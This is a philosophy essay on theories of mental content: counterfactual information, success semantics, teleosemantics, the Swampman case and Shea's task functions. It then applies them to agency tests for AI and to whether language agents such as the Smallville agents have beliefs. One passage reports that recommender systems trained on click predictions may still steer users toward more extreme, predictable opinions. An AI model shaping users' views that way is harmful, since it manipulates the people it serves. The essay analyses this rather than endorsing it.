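*Problems with An Objective Counterfactual Theory of Information* reports that Cohen and Meskin's definition conflicts with some simple properties of information flow. It clearly conflicts with the xerox principle, because counterfactuals aren't always transitive. Suppose the kitchen's ceiling light is on, it runs on mains electricity, and the robot's light sensor reads "bright".

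- If the light had not been on, somebody would have switched it off, and the sensor would not have read "bright".
- If the mains had failed, the ceiling light would not have been on.
- If the mains had failed, a battery lamp would have come on, and the sensor would still have read "bright".

On the counterfactual definition, the sensor carries information about the ceiling light, and the light carries information about the mains, but the sensor carries no information about the mains. If the ceiling light were off, the most likely reason would be that someone had flicked the switch, which doesn't turn on the battery lamp, so the sensor would detect no light. But if the mains failed, the battery lamp would come on and the sensor would still detect light.

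Dretske would say that the sensor never carried the information that the ceiling light was on, since the lamp could have produced the same reading. He keeps the xerox principle by being stricter about each link. Cohen and Meskin allow weaker links, so we have to check each chain from end to end. That seems manageable for a robot with one sensor, but it is a more serious problem if we want to explain how information gets from a distant object through many stages of a brain.

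Hilmi Demir objected that the definition also breaks the rule that an event carrying the information that B and the information that C should carry the information that both are true. But his argument depends on a situation in which B and C are both false. "B and C" is false even if only one of them is, so the nearest situation in which it is false will be either the nearest one without B or the nearest one without C. By assumption, the event would not have occurred in either, so the rule holds on Lewis's account of counterfactuals.

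Andrea Scarantino's objection about the peanut is harder to answer. Cohen and Meskin ignore what the investigators know in defining information, so they hold that the empty third shell gives both of them the same information. They say only one investigator knows where the peanut is because of what that investigator had already learned from shells 1 and 2. But if the peanut had not been under shell 4, it could easily have been under shell 1 or 2, and shell 3 would still have been empty. So the counterfactual appears to be false, and the empty shell carries no information to anyone that the peanut is under shell 4. Yet one investigator has just found out where it is by looking at that shell.

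Cohen and Meskin could say that the three empty shells carry the information together, because if the peanut had not been under shell 4, one of those shells would not have been empty. This explains how the investigator could know the answer at the end. It explains less well why turning over the third shell in particular revealed the answer, which Dretske's *k* explains easily.

### The state of the debate

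Many philosophers now define information more loosely than Dretske did. Scarantino argues in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* that an alarm call carries information by changing the probabilities of states of affairs, relative to some background data. It doesn't have to make anything certain, and no law has to guarantee the connection. If a horse is in the field 20 per cent of the time, and H raises the probability to 95 per cent, then H carries information about horses, even if the animal is occasionally a cow. Scarantino and Piccinini likewise say in *Information without Truth* that spots carry natural information about measles because the two are reliably correlated. They distinguish this from the information carried by three rings of a bus bell, which depends on a convention.

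Looser definitions suit biology and everyday speech, where signals are seldom perfect, but they make it harder to derive a single content from information. H also raises the probability that there is a mammal in the field, that there is a horse-shaped pattern on the girl's retina, and that there is some hay nearby. A theory of content has to identify which of these H is about, and the changes in probability aren't enough to do that. Without the requirement of a law, it is also more important to explain where the probabilities come from. If they only summed up past occurrences, the neighbour's waltzes would count again.

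Uslu (2024), in *Fodor's Asymmetric Dependency Theory*, treats asymmetric dependence as central to Fodor's theory of representation and defends it. Artiga (2012) describes Jesse Prinz's account as a combination of Fodor's and Dretske's. Prinz requires that a concept be lawfully connected to a kind of thing, and that things of that kind caused the person to form the concept. If the girl formed H on meeting a horse, cows at dusk don't become part of its content. But if she formed it on meeting a cow at dusk, Prinz's theory seems to make H about cows, even if she has applied it almost only to horses since.

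No solution has general support. According to the encyclopedia, the recurring difficulty is separating the causes that fix content from other causes without tacitly assuming facts about meaning. The philosopher Frances Egan goes further, arguing in an online discussion, *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, that none of the available theories, whether they appeal to information or to biological function, picks out contents as precise as we normally take mental representations to have. For example, whatever connects a state to cows also connects it to stages in the life of a cow, yet thinking about a cow seems different from thinking about one of its stages.

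Most causal theorists claim to give only sufficient conditions for content, so that a state could get its content in some other way. They need this because people think about unicorns, which have never caused anything. Angela Mendelovici argues that the theories also have trouble with states that are false every time they occur. Someone might represent objects as having a fixed heaviness that depends on the object alone, and so wrongly expect a rock that is hard to lift on Earth to be just as hard to lift on the Moon. Nothing has that property, so no instance of it ever caused the representation, but we seem to need the representation to explain the mistake.

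Even so, these theories fail by not making content precise enough. Their failures give no reason to think that the robot's charge pattern might be about the neighbour's waltzes. A lawful or counterfactual connection to spoons may not be sufficient to make a state about spoons, but it is a good reason to take the state to be about spoons rather than about something that merely happened to be around at the time.

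Desires are a further difficulty, because people usually have them when the thing they want is absent. Clear floors don't cause the robot to want a clear floor, and if anything in the kitchen activates that desire, it is a dirty floor. Fodor can answer that beliefs and desires are built from the same inner symbols, so a symbol that gets its content from the floors the robot sees can keep that content when it is part of a desire. This is plausible for people, but a simple robot's desire may be nothing more than a setting on a chip that steers the wheels and the gripper, with no part that clear floors could ever cause. It seems more natural to work out what such a setting is about from its effects than from its causes.

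## Content fixed by successful action and by history

The kitchen robot's desire for a clear floor brings about a clear floor when all goes well, but clear floors don't activate the desire. Some theories therefore make a state's content depend on its effects as well as its causes. Others make it depend on why the system has the state, which matters a great deal if the system came into existence by accident.

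### Stalnaker's two-sided account

Robert Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984) uses both effects and causes to fix the content of beliefs and desires. Stanley quotes its definitions in *“Assertion” and Intentionality*. Someone who desires a thing is disposed to do whatever would probably bring it about if their beliefs were true. Someone who believes a thing is disposed to do whatever would probably satisfy their desires if that and all their other beliefs were true.

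Since each definition relies on the other, together they allow too many belief-desire descriptions of the same behaviour. The kitchen robot drives to any spoon and puts it in the bin. Someone could claim that the robot wants the neighbour's radio to stop, and that whenever a spoon lands somewhere, the robot believes that binning whatever is there would stop the radio. If those beliefs were true, the robot's behaviour would satisfy that desire, and the description correctly predicts the behaviour wherever the spoon lands.

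Stalnaker excludes such descriptions by adding a condition about causes. A belief that P is a state that, under optimal conditions, a system is in only if P is true, and because P (or something that entails P) is true. The robot's charge pattern A can meet this condition for the belief that there is a spoon beside the stove. The pattern can't meet the condition for a belief about how to stop the radio, because binning spoons has no effect on the radio and the pattern occurs anyway. The causal requirement also rules out a belief about the waltz that happened to be playing whenever the pattern occurred.

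The phrase "optimal conditions" raises the same problem as Stampe's fidelity conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even if only dogs cause a certain state in good light, we still need a reason to say that the state means "dog" and not "dog in good light".

In *Practical Belief and Philosophical Theory*, Pettit (1998) explains how Stalnaker applies the behavioural side of the account to all of an agent's beliefs at once. The combined content of these beliefs is the set of possible worlds in which the agent's behaviour would best satisfy its desires, and the agent believes whatever is true in all of those worlds. Suppose the spoon could be beside the stove, the window or the door, and the lid of the bin could be open or shut, which makes six possibilities. If the robot heads for the stove and is not prepared to lift the lid, its behaviour suits only one of them. So it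 believes that the spoon is beside the stove and that the lid is open. It also believes that the spoon is not beside the door, even if no separate part of its memory records this.

This is convenient for describing a robot but causes problems for describing people. Mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so on this account everyone believes all of them, including theorems that nobody has thought of. Everyone also believes whatever follows from their beliefs, which Stanley calls "shockingly at odds with common sense". Stalnaker knew about such examples, but he thought his account of belief was promising enough to justify trying to explain them away.

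### Success semantics

In 1927 the philosopher Frank Ramsey discussed a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar. Avoiding the caterpillars is useful if and only if they are poisonous, and Ramsey suggested that we might call any set of actions with this feature a belief that they are poisonous. In 1990 J. T. Whyte turned this suggestion into a general theory called success semantics. On this theory, a belief's truth condition is whatever would guarantee that, whenever the belief and a desire together cause an action, the action satisfies the desire.

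Suppose a woman crosses the road for coffee because she thinks the café there is open. It is shut, but she gets coffee from a cart outside. Her action succeeds by luck, which doesn't make her belief true or mean that it was about the cart. The same belief would have sent her across the road if she had wanted a table to work at, and the cart would not have satisfied that desire.

The theory also gives a good answer about the girl who sees a cow at dusk and has brain state H. If she wants a ride, H makes her walk up to the animal with a saddle, and her plan will work only if the animal is a horse. So H means "horse" and not "horse or cow". It doesn't mean a pattern on her retina either, because the pattern alone wouldn't get her a ride.

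We can't determine the content of the kitchen robot's beliefs until we know the content of its desires. If it wants a clear floor, charge pattern A is true when there is something on the floor in the right place. If it wants a camera image without dark patches, the pattern is true when something there makes a dark patch in the image.

Whyte tried to solve this problem by starting with basic desires. Roughly, a basic desire is for whatever makes it go away and makes the agent more likely to repeat what led to that result. A blow to the stomach might get rid of a desire for cherries, but it wouldn't encourage anyone to repeat what led to the blow.

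Whyte saw that this account was incomplete. If someone slips cherries into a woman's handbag without her noticing, she has the cherries she wanted, but nothing reinforces her behaviour. If she can't tell imitation cherries from real ones, the imitations will reinforce it just as well. Whyte therefore asked what would continue to satisfy her however much her senses improved. Anandi Hattiangadi objects that we can't decide what counts as an improvement without making assumptions about what the woman wants.

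### The locked cupboard

*Success semantics* (Nanay, 2012) discusses two other objections, both about the word "guarantee". Simon Blackburn points out that a true belief won't guarantee success if the agent's other beliefs are false. A man who correctly believes that the cookies are in the cupboard won't get them if he wrongly thinks the cupboard is in the garage.

The standard reply treats beliefs like the unknowns in simultaneous equations:

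- If beliefs 1, 2 and 3 are true, fetching the cookies will succeed.
- If beliefs 1, 4 and 5 are true, hiding the cookies from the children will succeed.
- If beliefs 1, 6 and 7 are true, telling a guest where to find them will succeed.

The content of belief 1 is whatever it contributes to the success of all three actions. This is a sensible way to deal with background beliefs, but it is like solving simultaneous equations, which can have more than one solution. As the story about the radio illustrates, someone could reassign the contents of many beliefs and desires together so that the actions would still succeed if the beliefs were true.

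Robert Brandom argues that a person whose beliefs are all true can still fail to get what he wants. A man who wants cookies may be right about the cookies, the cupboard and the way to the kitchen, but the cupboard may be locked, and he may never have thought about locks. Whyte replies that the man also believes that nothing will get in his way, and that this belief is false if the cupboard is locked.

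Nanay rejects this reply. If Whyte means a belief that people need before they will act, there may be no such belief. Failing to believe that there is an obstacle is different from believing that there is none, and people often try things that they think may fail. If Whyte means whatever further belief would guarantee success, then success follows by definition and the theory becomes empty. Weakening "guarantees" to "makes much more likely" has its own problem, because an unlocked door also makes success much more likely, but a belief about where the cookies are isn't about the door.

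Nanay responds by limiting the theory to the states that directly guide movements, such as the man's representation of where the cupboard handle is as he reaches for it. This is closer to Ramsey's suggestion, which Ramsey didn't extend to beliefs expressed in words. In *Still Unsuccessful*, González de Prado Salas (2018) argues that neither Nanay's revision nor an earlier one by Jérôme Dokic and Pascal Engel solves the theory's problems.

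### How training recruits an indicator

Whyte's basic desires depend on reinforcement, which shapes behaviour over time. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske used the same process to explain the content of beliefs. We can illustrate his theory with a rat in a box where pressing a bar produces food, but only when a light is on:

1. The rat has an inner state, C, that occurs when the light is on. At first C indicates the light but has no effect on the rat's paws.
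2. The rat presses the bar now and then. It gets food if the light is on and nothing if the light is off.
3. The food strengthens a connection between C and pressing the bar, because C occurs when the light is on.
4. C now has the function of indicating that the light is on. If a knock on the head sets it off in the dark, it misrepresents.

In Dretske's terms, training recruits C as a cause of movement because of what C indicates. Suppose the rat has another state, D, that occurs whenever a radio down the corridor plays a waltz, and the waltz has nothing to do with the light. If the light is on half the time, pressing the bar when C occurs always produces food, but pressing it when D occurs does so only half the time. Training will therefore favour C. When the trained rat presses the bar at the right moment, it is no accident that the state moving its paw is correlated with the light.

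Dretske's later paper *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004) distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. Moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and the program are structuring causes, which explain why moving the mouse has that effect. In the rat, electrical activity triggers the press. But the activity has this effect partly because C indicated the light during training, so what C indicates helps explain the behaviour, unlike the meaning of the soprano's words, which doesn't help explain why the glass shatters.

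Someone could object that this explains how the rat acquired its habit, but not why its paw moves today. Dretske can accept that, because he wants to explain why C causes pressing rather than something else. New behaviour is harder for the theory to explain. A person who learns that the shop shuts at six may respond by doing something they have never done before, so no past reward connected that belief with that action.

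Dretske also held that the theory doesn't apply to instincts. A moth may dive when it hears a bat because diving saved its ancestors, but what the moth's own states indicate didn't shape the reflex. By the same reasoning, a kitchen robot whose engineer wired the camera to the wheels would not have beliefs in Dretske's sense, though an identical robot that had learned the connection might. This difference is surprising because the two robots would behave alike in every kitchen.

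Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, though parts of the failure suggest how to build a better theory. One difficulty is that a state can be useful without being a good indicator. Suppose a rabbit runs whenever a shadow passes over it, and only 1 shadow in 20 comes from a hawk. Running uses 1 unit of energy, and staying put when there is a hawk does harm equivalent to losing 100 units. Ignoring a shadow then does an average harm of 0.05 × 100 = 5 units, so the rabbit should run, even though its alarm is false 19 times out of 20. Selection or learning could preserve such an alarm even if it had never been a reliable sign of hawks.

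### The frog and the fly

Ruth Millikan's theory handles the rabbit case better. It is a form of teleosemantics, which explains content by biological functions. Roughly, a part's function is whatever earlier parts of its kind did that explains why parts of that kind still exist. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but animals with hearts survived because their hearts pumped, so only pumping is the function. A diseased heart still has this function even if it can no longer pump. Since a part can fail to perform its function, Millikan can also explain how a representation can be false.

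The standard example is a frog that shoots out its tongue at flies. Certain cells connected to its eye fire when a small dark thing moves past, and they also fire if an experimenter flicks a lead pellet through the air. Whether the frog has made a mistake about the pellet depends on what the firing means.

| Proposed content | Reason for choosing it | True of the pellet? |
|---|---|---|
| There is a small dark moving thing | It is what the cells respond to | Yes |
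| There is a fly | Flies are the usual cause in the pond | No |
| There is food | Food is why snapping helped the frog's ancestors | No |

For Millikan, the frog's signal means food. She looks at the parts of the frog that use the signal and asks what had to be true for them to do their job, rather than what usually causes the signal. Snapping kept frogs alive only when there was something nourishing to catch. Similarly, the rabbit's alarm means that there is a hawk, because only the occasions with hawks explain why running from shadows was worthwhile.

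Fodor objected that natural selection can't determine whether the frog represents food or small dark things. In the frog's pond, snapping at food and snapping at small dark things were the same behaviour, so selection couldn't have favoured one over the other. Millikan can reply that only the fact that the targets were food explains why frogs survived, since they would have starved in a pond where the small dark things were specks of grit. But people who agree about the frog's history can still disagree about what the frog represents. The philosopher Karen Neander preferred the content "small dark moving thing" because it matches what the frog's visual system can detect.

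Millikan (2021), in *A Bet With Peacocke*, holds that something entirely new in an individual can still have a function that derives from evolutionary history. For example, a chameleon's skin has a mechanism whose function is to match whatever the animal is sitting on. If the chameleon sits on a pattern that no chameleon has seen before, the new pattern on its skin has the function of matching that one. Brains could likewise have a general function of forming beliefs that match new situations, so a theory based on evolution may be able to explain thoughts that no ancestor ever had.

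### Swampman

Davidson's "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987) describes a being with no history. Davidson is standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes, destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy, and nobody can tell the difference.

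Swampman passes every version of the counterfactual test that Davidson would have passed. If a friend tells him that the corner shop now shuts at six, he will leave work earlier, and if he loses his taste for coffee, he will stop going to the café. The pathways in his brain are the same as Davidson's were, and each of his memories (or states exactly like memories, if a memory requires a past) affects many different actions, so he isn't using a lookup table.

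Davidson nevertheless denied that Swampman has any thoughts. Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends because he never met them, and he means nothing by the sound "house" because he never learned it from houses. Davidson had no objection to artificial thinkers, and said in a footnote that Swampman only needs time to acquire the right causal history.

In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan (2014) agrees with this verdict but puts more weight on evolution. She gave her own version of the case in her 1984 book, where she denied that an accidental double of the reader would have any beliefs, intentions or hopes. Swampman's organs have no functions because nothing selected them. Thinking is no more his brain's function than making good soup for cannibals would be. Nothing determines whether he is using his brain correctly, so Millikan concludes that he thinks neither truly nor falsely, and therefore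 doesn't think at all.

She also argues that a science of human psychology can't include Swampman. We can learn about one human being from others because people share ancestors, copied genes and similar selection pressures. We could learn about Swampman by studying Davidson, since they have the same physical structure. Without that link to Davidson, studying other people would give us no reason to expect anything of a chance arrangement of molecules. This argument shows that Swampman isn't biologically human, but it shows that he has no beliefs only if we assume that beliefs require a suitable evolutionary history, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

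Millikan's strongest argument is that counterfactuals about what Swampman would recognise don't settle what his states are about. Someone who thinks he has beliefs about Davidson's wife will say that he is disposed to recognise her. But he might fail to recognise her in a clever disguise, and he might mistake a woman in Australia for her if they ever met. He would also take mechanical rabbits at a theme park for real ones. To say what his states are about, we have to decide which of these possible encounters count. We can't do this by calling some of them "normal", because Swampman has no species or past to determine what is normal for him.

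This is a serious problem for anyone who wants present dispositions to determine exactly what a belief is about, but less serious for the claim that Swampman has beliefs of some kind. We can tell that he is looking for milk by watching him try another shop when the first is closed, even if we can't say whether his state would also apply to an imitation he couldn't distinguish from milk. Appealing to history also leaves some contents undetermined, as the dispute about the frog shows.

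### A play typed by a monkey

In reply to the historical verdict, Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit argue that *Macbeth* would be no worse a play if a monkey had typed it by hitting keys at random, because the plot, the poetry and the effect on an audience would be the same. Likewise, they think, a state that plays the role of a belief is a belief, however it came to play that role.

Davidson's comparison with sunburn supports the other side. A burn is sunburn only if the sun caused it, so two people could have identical burns, only one of which is sunburn. Whether Swampman has beliefs depends partly on whether "belief" is more like "good play" or "sunburn".

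The comparison with the play has a weakness. The monkey's text makes sense because the audience already speaks English, a language with a long history, but nobody gives Swampman's brain states a meaning in this way. So the example supports the idea that a thing's accidental origin doesn't stop it from having the qualities it now has, but it doesn't show that a thing can have meaning without any history.

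The comparison with sunburn also has limits. A doctor who wants to know how much a burn will hurt doesn't need to know whether the sun or a lamp caused it. Similarly, Swampman's inner organisation seems enough to explain why he goes to the shop before six. Someone who denies that he believes the shop shuts at six needs another word for the state that makes him hurry, and will use that word in most of the explanations where the rest of us use "believes".

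The disagreement may therefore be partly about words, a possibility Millikan takes seriously. She lists four things that are normally true together when a man thinks of his wife: he belongs to a species with an evolutionary past, he has a personal history that includes her, his brain is suitably wired, and he is disposed to respond to her and affect her. Ordinary speakers have never had to decide what to say when the first two are missing. But Millikan thinks the dispute is not only about words, because without history nothing would settle which person the thought was about.

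The Swampman case still makes many people unwilling to accept historical theories. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* describes an informal survey of philosophers sympathetic to naturalistic explanations of the mind, in which Swampman was their main obstacle to adopting teleosemantics. *What really lives in the swamp* (2025) suggests treating Swampman as an illustration, and maintains that the standard objections to the case then don't apply. It describes a version of teleosemantics in which representation is a scientific kind whose members must have a certain history of selection. Scientists may well find such a kind useful, but their definition needn't settle what everyone else means by "belief".

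### Shea's middle course

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) requires both a present pattern of behaviour and a reason for the pattern. Shea begins with what he calls task functions. Bringing about an outcome is a task function of a system if it meets two conditions:

1. The system produces the outcome robustly, which means in response to a range of inputs and in a range of external conditions.
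2. Either the outcome's effects have helped to stabilise the system's production of it, through natural selection, learning or the system's own persistence, or somebody designed the system to produce it.

On Shea's theory, a system's inner states get their content from the relations to the world, such as correlations, that explain how the system achieves these outcomes. The kitchen robot's charge patterns can be about objects on the floor because their correlation with those objects explains how the robot clears the floor, as its engineers designed it to do. Unlike Dretske's theory of beliefs, Shea's doesn't require the robot to have learned this for itself.

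"Persistence" applies to a creature whose behaviour helps keep it alive. Finding food keeps an animal alive, and being alive is part of why it goes on finding food. This can happen within a single life, without any offspring or ancestors, so Swampman could meet this condition soon after he comes into existence.

| System | Does it produce the outcome robustly? | Is there a suitable history or design? |
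|---|---|---|
| The kitchen robot | Yes | Yes, through design |
| The trained rat | Yes | Yes, through learning |
| A coin-tossing machine that a showman kept after ten right turns | No | No, though its past success is why he kept it |
| Swampman in his first minute | Yes | No |
| Swampman after some weeks | Yes | Yes, through learning and persistence |

The showman's machine shows why a history of success isn't enough. The machine is still on the stage because it reached the spoon, but keeping it there doesn't make the next coin any more likely to fall the right way.

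*Swampman, Etiology, and Content* (Lalor 1998) also looks for a position between the extremes. It argues that Swampman's states come to have content, but that content depends on structures whose continued presence has the kind of cause that gives them a function. On both views, Swampman lacks beliefs only at first.

Shea has a good reason to appeal to history. Swampman robustly does many things in his first minute, including warming the air around him, and we need to know which of these count as successes. A history of learning or survival can pick out the successes. A functionalist can reply that Swampman's present dispositions can also pick them out. For example, if he drops a bottle of milk, he will go back for another, but if a draught cools the air around him, he may do nothing.

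Suppose Swampman sets off for the shop in his first minute and again a month later. The middle course also has the odd consequence that only the later trip involves beliefs about the shop, even though the same kind of brain process leads to the same kind of movement both times and we can predict both trips equally well. Someone who accepts this must think that explaining behaviour by beliefs involves more than predicting it and identifying the organisation that produced it. Shea does think so, since his explanations also cover why the system has come to succeed at the task.

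### An accidental origin and an accidental regularity

When we call something an accident, we can easily confuse the probability that a system would come to have a certain internal organisation with the probability that its behaviour will fit a belief-desire description, given that organisation.

The first probability, that of coming to exist at all, is extremely small for Swampman. The second depends on how his brain works now, so if Davidson would have found his way home on 99 evenings out of 100, Swampman will too. Somebody might well build the coin-tossing machine, but however it came to exist, its chance of going the right way at the next turn is one half.

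A good history can't make up for a lack of regularity in present behaviour either. Suppose the kitchen robot trained for years and put thousands of spoons in the bin, but its camera has now failed and its wheels turn at random. If it reaches a spoon now, it does so by luck. Its past may explain what its inner states are supposed to be about, but those states no longer guide it.

The argument against accidental fit therefore applies to the broken robot but not to Swampman. His behaviour supports predictions about cases that never arise, and a single organisation explains why he would respond sensibly in all of them. Millikan can accept this and still deny that he has beliefs, but her reason has to be that his states lack functions and definite contents, not that his behaviour fits the description by luck.

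## Applying the distinction to artificial systems

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a computer science version of the argument against accidental fit. Its example is a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock's size suits the goal of stopping the water, but the rock would be no bigger if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. A firm that charges the most profitable price is different, because it would probably change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

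Kenton and colleagues define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its acts had different effects on the world. A policy, as in the theorem about planners, pairs each situation with an act. Testing a robot against this definition means changing the effects of its acts, whereas the tests in the kitchen changed where the spoon was, or what the robot believed or wanted. For example, an engineer could swap two wires so that steering left turned the robot right. An agent that found this out would start steering the other way.

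### The mouse and the cheese

In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9, and otherwise on the left. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

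The second product covers the lucky case in which the mouse slips left and the cheese is there. Going left gives the remaining 0.3, so the mouse should go right. A change in the ice or the cheese can reverse this choice.

| Chance of reaching the chosen side (*p*) | Chance that the cheese is on the right (*q*) | Chance of cheese if it goes right | Chance of cheese if it goes left |
|---|---|---|---|
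| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

A clockwork mouse that always turned right would make the best choice in the first and last rows. Only the middle rows would show that its success was accidental.

The real mouse has to be aware of the change, so the definition seems to presuppose the kind of state it was meant to help us find. Kenton and colleagues suggest letting the mouse play the game many times. The experimenter changes the ice or the cheese in every round, waits until the mouse's behaviour settles, and compares it with its earlier behaviour. The experimenter then needs to assume only that the mouse can learn.

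The same method can show what the mouse wants. Suppose its position no longer affects whether it gets any cheese. If it then stops adjusting to the ice, it wanted to reach a particular square only for the sake of the cheese. The method can't show whether the kitchen robot wants a clear floor or an image without dark patches if the robot perceives the floor only through its camera. We could feed the camera a recording, so that the floor no longer affected the image, and see whether the robot still adjusted the way it cleared the floor. But the robot couldn't learn about any further changes to the floor, so its failure to adjust to them wouldn't show which it wanted.

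Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies agents and their goals, but the proof relies on strong assumptions. One is that every agent responds to every change by maximising expected utility, which people often fail to do. The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the experimenter left out the cheese, the mouse's goal would seem to be a position on the ice.

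Kenton and colleagues apply the method to a system that recommends articles. In 2021, Tom Everitt, one of Kenton's co-authors, and four other researchers had proposed rewarding such systems for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks, to stop them from nudging people towards more extreme and predictable opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that designers usually build such a model from past clicks. If people's opinions had responded differently to recommendations, the model would have made different predictions, and the system would have learned to recommend different articles. So on one plausible reading of the proposal, the system would still influence people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

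### Could a lookup table pass?

Kenton and colleagues deny that a thermostat is an agent, because it would keep switching the heater on in the cold even if someone altered the heater to cool the room. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the altered heater. Similarly, for most systems trained by reward, they consider the training process an agent but generally not the policy it produces, because nothing changes that policy once training ends.

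Whether a lookup table like Block's could pass depends on what we count as its policy. Suppose a table controls a mechanical mouse in the cheese game. Each round can end in four ways, on the left or the right and with or without cheese, so there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible histories of ten rounds. The programmers write a sensible next move for each history. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side, its history will soon lead to entries that send it the other way.

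The table meets the definition if the policy is what the mouse does once it has had time to learn, but not if the policy is the whole table, because changes in the ice don't alter the table's entries. On the second reading, a real mouse might not meet the definition either, since there may be a fixed fact about what a mouse with its brain would do after each possible history. The first reading is therefore more reasonable, and it means the definition excludes the rock but not the table.

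*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) turns the definition into three conditions, one of which is that the system can represent how its actions relate to outcomes. This condition might exclude the table, which has a move for every history but no separate record of how slippery the ice is.

### Formalising the intentional stance

Dennett asked whether treating a system as rational helps to predict it. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) suggests checking instead whether the system's physical workings are consistent with having beliefs and a goal. (A POMDP is a standard mathematical model of decisions made with incomplete information.) The system passes this test if we can interpret its internal states as beliefs that update correctly and its actions as the best ones given those beliefs.

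*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) considers only behaviour, but assumes that an observer knows how the system would respond to every possible series of inputs. The observer interprets the system by imagining an environment for it and a goal within that environment. The interpretation is permissible if no other behaviour would give the system a better chance of achieving the goal at least once.

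They prove that every system has a permissible interpretation, although it may be trivial. We could say, for example, that the coin-tossing machine has a goal that it will achieve whatever it does. They also prove that a system's behaviour can be the only best one under some interpretation if and only if that behaviour is deterministic. This condition excludes a machine that tosses a truly random coin but not Dennett's lectern, since we can easily imagine an environment in which staying still is the only way to succeed.

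Even under sensible interpretations, the same behaviour can fit different beliefs. Suppose a blind robot wants to pick up a spoon that is equally likely to be beside the stove or beside the window. It closes its gripper beside the stove, can't feel whether it has caught anything, and goes on to the window. We could describe it as still thinking the chances are even, or as now certain that the spoon was beside the window, because nothing it does next will matter if it has already succeeded. Going to the window makes sense under both descriptions. McGregor and colleagues show that interpretations of the second kind, in which the system updates as though it had learned that it hasn't yet succeeded, are always permissible when its memory is unlimited. They see the variety of interpretations as a strength of their framework, and they leave open whether a true agent needs anything more.

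### Language agents

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that some existing AI systems have beliefs and desires according to most theories of those states. They focus mainly on language agents, which combine a large language model (a neural network that produces text in response to text) with a memory and a way of making plans.

Their main example is a group of agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town, Smallville. The program records what each agent observes as English sentences in a file, alongside a description of the agent's job, relationships and goals. It repeatedly prompts the language model for the most important memories, the general conclusions that follow from them and what the agent should do next. The resulting plan controls what the agent does, though the plan can change during the day.

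One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent went round the town inviting everyone, asked them what activities they would like, and included their suggestions in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that, without the goal, its many conversations that day would have little in common.

| Theory | What beliefs or desires require | Does a language agent qualify? |
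|---|---|---|
| Representationalism, as in Fodor | Inner states that have content, cause behaviour and largely obey everyday psychology | Yes |
| Stalnaker's account | Tendencies to act in ways that would satisfy the desires if the beliefs were true | Yes |
| Interpretationism, as in Dennett and Davidson | Behaviour that makes good sense in the light of those beliefs and desires | Yes |
| Lewis's functionalism | States that fill the roles in everyday psychology | Yes |
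| Psychofunctionalism | States that fill the roles scientists find in human minds | Perhaps not |
| Theories that include conscious experience | Tendencies to have certain feelings, such as pleasure | Not clearly, unless it is conscious |

The strongest part of their case is the way the agent uses its file. If somebody changed the date of the party in the file, we would expect the invitations, the schedule and the answers to the neighbours' questions to change too. One record would affect many acts, as it does in the machine that keeps notes about the shop, whereas a lookup table has no such record.

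They are less convincing about content. They think Fodor's first requirement is easy to meet because English sentences can be true or false. But the sentences in a note stuck to a fridge can also be true or false, and the fridge has no beliefs. The sentences must mean something to the agent, which on Fodor's own theory of content requires lawful connections between the sentences and the things they are about. Smallville provides some of these, since an agent's file records that a stove is on because the simulated stove is on. When the agent writes about love or France, its words are connected to those things mostly through text that people wrote.

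Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also want to avoid ascribing beliefs to puppets. Their *AI Wellbeing* proposes a Reality Requirement, which rules out beliefs in any system whose behaviour we have to explain through someone else's beliefs and desires about that behaviour. They use it to deny that Microsoft has beliefs. If Microsoft sues Google, a lawyer files the papers, and we explain the filing through that lawyer's beliefs about what Microsoft is doing. Pettit would disagree, and the requirement seems too strict for a cooperative whose procedures lead it to a decision that no member would have reached alone. It also has the odd result that Block's machine fails because its programmers had beliefs about every reply, while an identical machine that arose by cosmic accident would pass.

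A language agent might be a puppet if the language model inside it has beliefs and desires about what the agent does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the case for beliefs in the model alone is much weaker. They add that if the model does have beliefs and desires, an artificial system still has them, though not the one they had in mind. According to HKU Bulletin's *Does AI Have a Mind?*, Goldstein is unsure whether today's AI has beliefs and desires of its own.

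### Libraries and librarians

A common objection is that language models only echo what people have written about their beliefs and desires. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) call this idea bibliotechnism, and in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* they defend it carefully before arguing against it. On this view, a language model is like a library or a photocopier, and its output gets its meaning from human authors.

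Language models constantly produce new sentences, which a photocopier can't do, but Lederman and Mahowald show that this alone doesn't refute bibliotechnism. A program that picks words at random from a biography might happen to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564". They hold that the name would still refer to the poet, but that the string as a whole would mean nothing because its order is a fluke. Another program might take that sentence from the biography and replace the name with "Barack Obama". The new sentence would be false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of sentences that people wrote.

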